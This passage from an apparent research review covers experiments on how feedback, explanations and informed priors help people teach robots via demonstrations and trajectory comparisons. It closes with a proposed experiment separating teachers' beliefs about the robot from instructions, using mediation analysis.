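| The robot trying plants that the teacher chose | 15.3% |
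| The robot trying five set plants, at the corners and center of the tray | 23.5% |

The last group did significantly better than each of the others (p < 0.001). Teachers who chose their own tests did only slightly better than those who saw nothing, which suggests that novices don't know which tests would be informative. Ana has the same problem if she tests the arm only on tables without a laptop.

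The advantage of the set tests may be partly due to how efficiency was scored. Each attempt by the robot took about 25 seconds, so five took about two minutes. If this time counted towards the 15-minute limit on each lesson, people in the last group could give at most seven demonstrations. Early demonstrations usually teach a robot the most, so a short lesson tends to score high on efficiency whatever the teacher believes.

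In both experiments, Sena and Howard manipulated what teachers could find out about the robot, but they did not score what the teachers believed.

### Naming the feature the robot is unsure about

Merker and colleagues compared showing teachers the problem with telling them about it. Their method treats inconsistency between demonstrations, such as a varying distance from the laptop, as a sign that the teacher may have neglected a feature. The robot then says it is uncertain about that feature and asks for more demonstrations.

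In the user study, 12 people guided a physical Franka arm that was carrying a mug. The researchers told everyone the four goals of the task, which were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from people. Each participant taught the arm in three conditions, and the order varied between participants:

- Unguided: the robot asked for a demonstration without giving any other information.
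- Rollout: the robot first carried out a movement based on its learned reward, then asked for a demonstration.
- Explanation: the robot named the neglected feature and asked for a demonstration that focused on it.

An experimenter read out the robot's lines. The explanation always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify the feature on its own. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations when the neglected feature was distance from a person and three when it was distance from the laptop. Merker and colleagues predicted that explanations would improve the learned reward and reduce workload, and that people would prefer them.

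| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation | Difference between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in normalized reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 | Not significant (p = 0.480) |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 | Not significant (p = 0.616) |

The results supported only the prediction about reward. Watching a rollout of the robot's behavior did not make people better teachers than having no guidance (p = 0.966). After a rollout, participants often reported emphasizing the wrong feature. Yet equal numbers of people preferred the rollout and the explanation. Some who preferred the rollout liked having a concrete path to correct, while those who preferred the explanation liked knowing where to direct their effort. One participant preferred no guidance, because knowing exactly what confused the robot meant thinking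 harder about how to correct it.

The improvement in reward depended heavily on how the learning algorithm treated the demonstrations. After an explanation, the algorithm assumed that the teacher had focused mainly on the named feature, and it weighted her demonstrations accordingly. It made no such assumption in the other two conditions. When Merker and colleagues removed this weighting from the explanation condition, the change in reward fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences still favoured explanations but were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). The explanation may have helped mainly by changing how the algorithm interpreted the next demonstrations.

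The explanations changed how people taught, but not quite as intended. When the robot named distance from the person, participants' average distances from the laptop varied about three times as much as in the other conditions. Participants seem to have been less careful about features the robot hadn't mentioned. Their average distance from the person barely changed, but it varied more between participants. Some had taken the request to mean they should stay as far away as possible, while others had shown the robot a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer.

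Merker and colleagues manipulated what teachers knew about the robot but did not score their beliefs about its reward. The reports of what people emphasized come closest to measuring those beliefs, but a participant could emphasize the laptop only because the robot had asked her to.

### Asking better questions

In the follow-up study *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had people choose between pairs of trajectories instead of demonstrating the task again. They tested two ways of making people's answers more useful.

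One method, called an informed prior, changes the assumptions the robot starts with. Ana's demonstrations wrongly suggest that the laptop doesn't matter, so a standard method would use its first questions to correct that mistake. The informed prior keeps what the demonstrations revealed about well-taught features but makes no assumption about the neglected one. It does assume that irrelevant objects, such as a fork on the table, have weights close to zero. The robot then asks the question expected to be most informative, usually a choice between trajectories that differ on the neglected feature.

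The other was an explanation, in which the robot named the feature it was uncertain about and asked the person to focus on that feature when comparing the trajectories.

Twelve people each tried both priors, with and without explanations. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions about each of two neglected features. They watched simulated trajectories on a screen, and a simulated demonstrator, rather than the participants, had given the robot the flawed demonstrations. The researchers also ran some of the resulting trajectories on a physical arm, but without participants.

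| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The informed prior improves the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Explanations improve the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Explanations make questions easier to answer | Supported (p = 0.002) |
| Explanations make the purpose of the questions clearer | Supported (p = 0.026) |
| Explanations make people feel better able to express what the robot needs to learn | Not supported (p = 0.113) |
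| People prefer to have explanations | Not supported (p = 0.231) |

The prior and the explanation together helped more than expected from their separate effects (p = 0.002). Explanations also reduced workload from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. They had not reduced it significantly in the earlier study, perhaps because guiding an arm takes physical effort however much the teacher knows. The average physical demand score on the questionnaire was 3.8 for answering questions with explanations and 31.7 for giving demonstrations with explanations, although different people took part in the two studies.

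The informed prior alone improved the reward about as much as the explanation did (p = 0.976 for the difference), although 12 people are too few to show that the gains were equal. The prior changed which questions the robot asked, but not what the researchers told participants. A robot can therefore learn more from the same people without anyone telling them what it has learned, although participants might have guessed some of this from the questions.

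The result about the purpose of the questions comes from participants' own ratings of whether they understood what each question was meant to find out and whether the questions seemed random. They had just received an explanation of the purpose, and no one tested what they thought the robot had already learned. As in the first study, Merker and colleagues varied the information teachers received without scoring their beliefs.

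The learning algorithm again assumed that people did what the robot asked in its explanation. Like the researchers' model of demonstrations, it multiplied each feature's weight by the person's attention to that feature. After an explanation, it set attention to zero for every feature the robot didn't name.

This could cause a mistake if Ana ignores the request. Suppose she compares two routes by how upright they keep the cup, their distance from the laptop and how short they are. The first has features (0.9, 0.3, 0.9) and the second has (0.5, 0.5, 0.9). Under the weights she wants, the first scores 0.66 and the second 0.54. She picks the first because it keeps the cup more upright. An algorithm that assumes she looked only at distance will take her answer as evidence that she wants the arm to pass close to the laptop. Two participants' comments suggest that the risk is real. One didn't know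 how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features.

Adding explanations to the standard method lowered the final reward in simulation, but raised it with real participants after ten questions (p = 0.001). Even without an explanation, a simulated person weighs every feature as the true reward does, apart from random noise. Real people probably find that difficult, so they benefit more from knowing which features to focus on.

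### A robot that shows what it expects

An earlier study, *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), did measure how accurately teachers judged the robot. Participants taught a learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring in the bin with the same shape. As soon as the teacher picked an object, the learner could indicate which bin it predicted she would use. It moved faster when it was more confident. For example, a learner that gave the nearest bin a probability of 70% would move towards it at 70% of full speed.

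The researchers first simulated ideal teachers, who always choose the example that should most improve the learner, based on their estimate of what it knows. Without feedback, these teachers greatly overestimated what the learner knew. With feedback, their estimates were accurate in most cases, but their teaching improved only when the learner had started with the wrong assumptions. When the learner lacked a necessary feature, no choice of examples could fix the problem.

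In the online experiment, 87 people recruited on Mechanical Turk taught a virtual learner first without feedback and then with it. For each rule, Huang and colleagues calculated

mental model discrepancy = teacher's rating of how well the learner knows the rule − learner's actual performance on that rule

The teacher's rating and the learner's performance both run from 0 to 1. A teacher who gives a rating of 0.8 when the learner's performance is 0.5 overestimates the learner by 0.3, which is the discrepancy. The two scales don't match exactly, because the rating is how strongly she agrees that the learner has learned the rule, while performance is the average probability the learner gives to the correct bin. A change in the discrepancy is therefore easier to interpret than its size. Still, each rule depends on a different feature, so this measure shows more about what teachers think the robot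 has learned than one overall rating of its skill would.

Huang and colleagues gave different participants learners with different starting points, and feedback affected each group differently.

| Learner at the start | Accuracy of teachers' final ratings with feedback | Learner's final performance with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No preference between possible rules | Better for both rules | No significant difference |
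| Strong preference for the nearest bin | No significant improvement reported | Better |
| Unable to take shape into account | Better for the outer-ring rule | Worse |

Teachers' ratings and their teaching therefore improved in different groups. Beliefs may still matter to teaching. The learner with no initial preference could learn both rules without feedback, so a teacher who judged it more accurately had little left to improve. In the group whose learner couldn't take shape into account, teachers used the feedback to give more examples of a rule it could never learn, and realized this only after persisting for a while. In the group whose learner preferred the nearest bin, the ratings were apparently fairly accurate even without feedback. However, teachers rated the learner only at the end, and may have believed something different while choosing their examples. Feedback also always came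 in the second lesson, so practice may have contributed to the gains, although participants had already completed a practice task.

Huang and colleagues then tested the learner that preferred the nearest bin on a physical PR2 robot, with 17 university students. The robot turned its head towards the bin it predicted the teacher would use, but no one told the students what its gaze meant. Nine students worked out the meaning, while the other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from or nodding in acknowledgement.

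For the nine teachers who understood the gaze, the robot learned better with it than without it (p = 0.01). With the gaze, these teachers also gave a larger share of outer-ring examples, and their ratings became more accurate for the inner-ring rule only. We would expect this if their beliefs guided their teaching. The robot favored the nearest bin from the start, so teachers who realized that it already followed the inner-ring rule could concentrate on the outer-ring rule.

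The eight who misread the gaze showed none of these improvements. They still found it easier to tell what the robot knew when it used gaze (p = 0.049), another case in which people felt they understood more without measurably doing so. But the students decided for themselves what the gaze meant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Huang and colleagues describe these results only as trends.

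Their study varied the information given to teachers and measured the teachers' beliefs and the learner's performance. It did not report whether the teachers whose ratings became more accurate also had the learners that improved most.

### A better belief or just a better instruction

These experiments generally found that information about the robot can improve teaching, though not necessarily by making the teacher's beliefs about it more accurate. If the robot says it is uncertain about the laptop, Ana may realize that her lesson failed and plan a better one. Or she may simply do what the robot asked, and could then teach well while still believing that it had learned about the laptop.

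| Experiment | Information for the teacher | Belief about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sena and Howard, maze | Picture of successes and failures, with or without rules | Manipulated, not measured |
| Sena and Howard, plants | The robot's attempts | Manipulated, not measured |
| Merker and colleagues, demonstrations | A movement, or the name of a feature | Manipulated, not measured |
| Merker and colleagues, questions | The name of a feature | Manipulated, not measured |
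| Huang and colleagues | The bin the learner expected | Manipulated and measured |

Teachers can use most of this information to decide what to do next, as well as to learn what the robot has learned. A red area in the maze is an obvious place for the next demonstration. When the sorting robot looks at the wrong bin, the teacher can pick another object of the same kind without forming a general view of what the robot knows. The ideal teachers that Huang and colleagues simulated could use feedback only by updating their beliefs, but real teachers can also act on it directly.

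The rules in the maze experiment were closer to pure instructions, and adding them to the picture made no significant difference (p = 0.801). Teachers may have needed to know the robot's state rather than what to do next, but it is equally possible that the picture had already made the next step obvious. A group that got the rules without the picture would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

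Other methods needn't change a teacher's belief about the robot. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstration?*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues propose using a measure of the robot's uncertainty to suggest demonstrations to people. A teacher could follow these suggestions without knowing what the robot has learned.

People can also give better answers because they understand the question differently. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied how people compare short clips of behavior. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgments.) In one example, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. The vehicle earns more points in one clip but makes better decisions in the other. If a person prefers the second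 clip, a learning algorithm that assumes people always choose the one with more points will draw the wrong conclusion.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried showing people the relevant scores, training them to use a particular standard, and changing the wording of the question. Each method brought people's answers significantly closer to at least one of the standards an algorithm might assume. The researchers did not measure or manipulate people's beliefs about what a robot had learned, so their results show that better teaching data need not come from a better mental model of the robot's objective.

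People can also understand a robot better without teaching it better. In Yuan and colleagues' scouting game, full explanations gave players more accurate beliefs than brief ones did, but the scouts did not learn noticeably better. Perhaps this was because accepting or rejecting proposals gave players few ways to use what they knew. Someone who plans her own demonstrations has more opportunity to act on an accurate belief.

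### Separating belief from instruction

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving facts and instructions independently. Suppose the coffee arm undervalues both the laptop and keeping the cup upright. Researchers randomly assign teachers to four groups:

| | No instruction | Instruction to demonstrate routes near the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| No facts about the arm | Group 1 | Group 2 |
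| The arm's current weights | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Everyone would take a scored test of what they think the arm has learned, such as Sanneman and Shah's set of four tests. A random half of each group would take it before teaching and the rest afterward, in case the questions affected the teaching. The display of weights would be removed before the test and the lesson. The arm would have to use the same learning algorithm for everyone. Otherwise, some of the improvement might come from the algorithm's assumptions about the teacher, as in Merker and colleagues' study of demonstrations.

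If only the instructions matter, group 2 should teach as well as group 4. If teachers' beliefs matter too, group 4 should do better, especially on the cup, which the instruction doesn't mention. Teachers who know the weights can work out that the arm needs a lesson about the cup, and they may also know better when to stop. Counting demonstrations and testing the arm on new layouts would measure these benefits.

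Researchers could then estimate how much of the improvement is due to belief. Statisticians call this a mediation analysis, and in its simplest form it uses two equations:

belief score = a × information + other influences

teaching outcome = b × belief score + c × information + other influences

The information variable is 1 for teachers who saw the weights and 0 for those who didn't. The part of the improvement that passes through belief is a × b, and the rest is c. Suppose seeing the weights raises the average belief score by 0.4 (a), and among teachers with the same information, each extra point of belief score goes with an extra 0.05 of normalized reward (b). Belief then accounts for 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 of the improvement. If the total improvement is 0.03, the remaining 0.01 is c.

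The estimate of b is the weak point because researchers can randomly assign who sees the weights, but not who understands them. Careful people may both learn more from the display and give better demonstrations, which would make belief seem more important than it is. Researchers could adjust for general teaching ability by having participants give a practice lesson on a different task before anyone sees the weights. An unreliable belief test makes belief seem less important than it is.

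None of the experiments described in this section analyzes the correlation between teachers' belief scores and their results, and studies with 12 participants are far too small for such an analysis. A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. If the belief test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation shrinks to about 0.21 and the study needs about 170 people.
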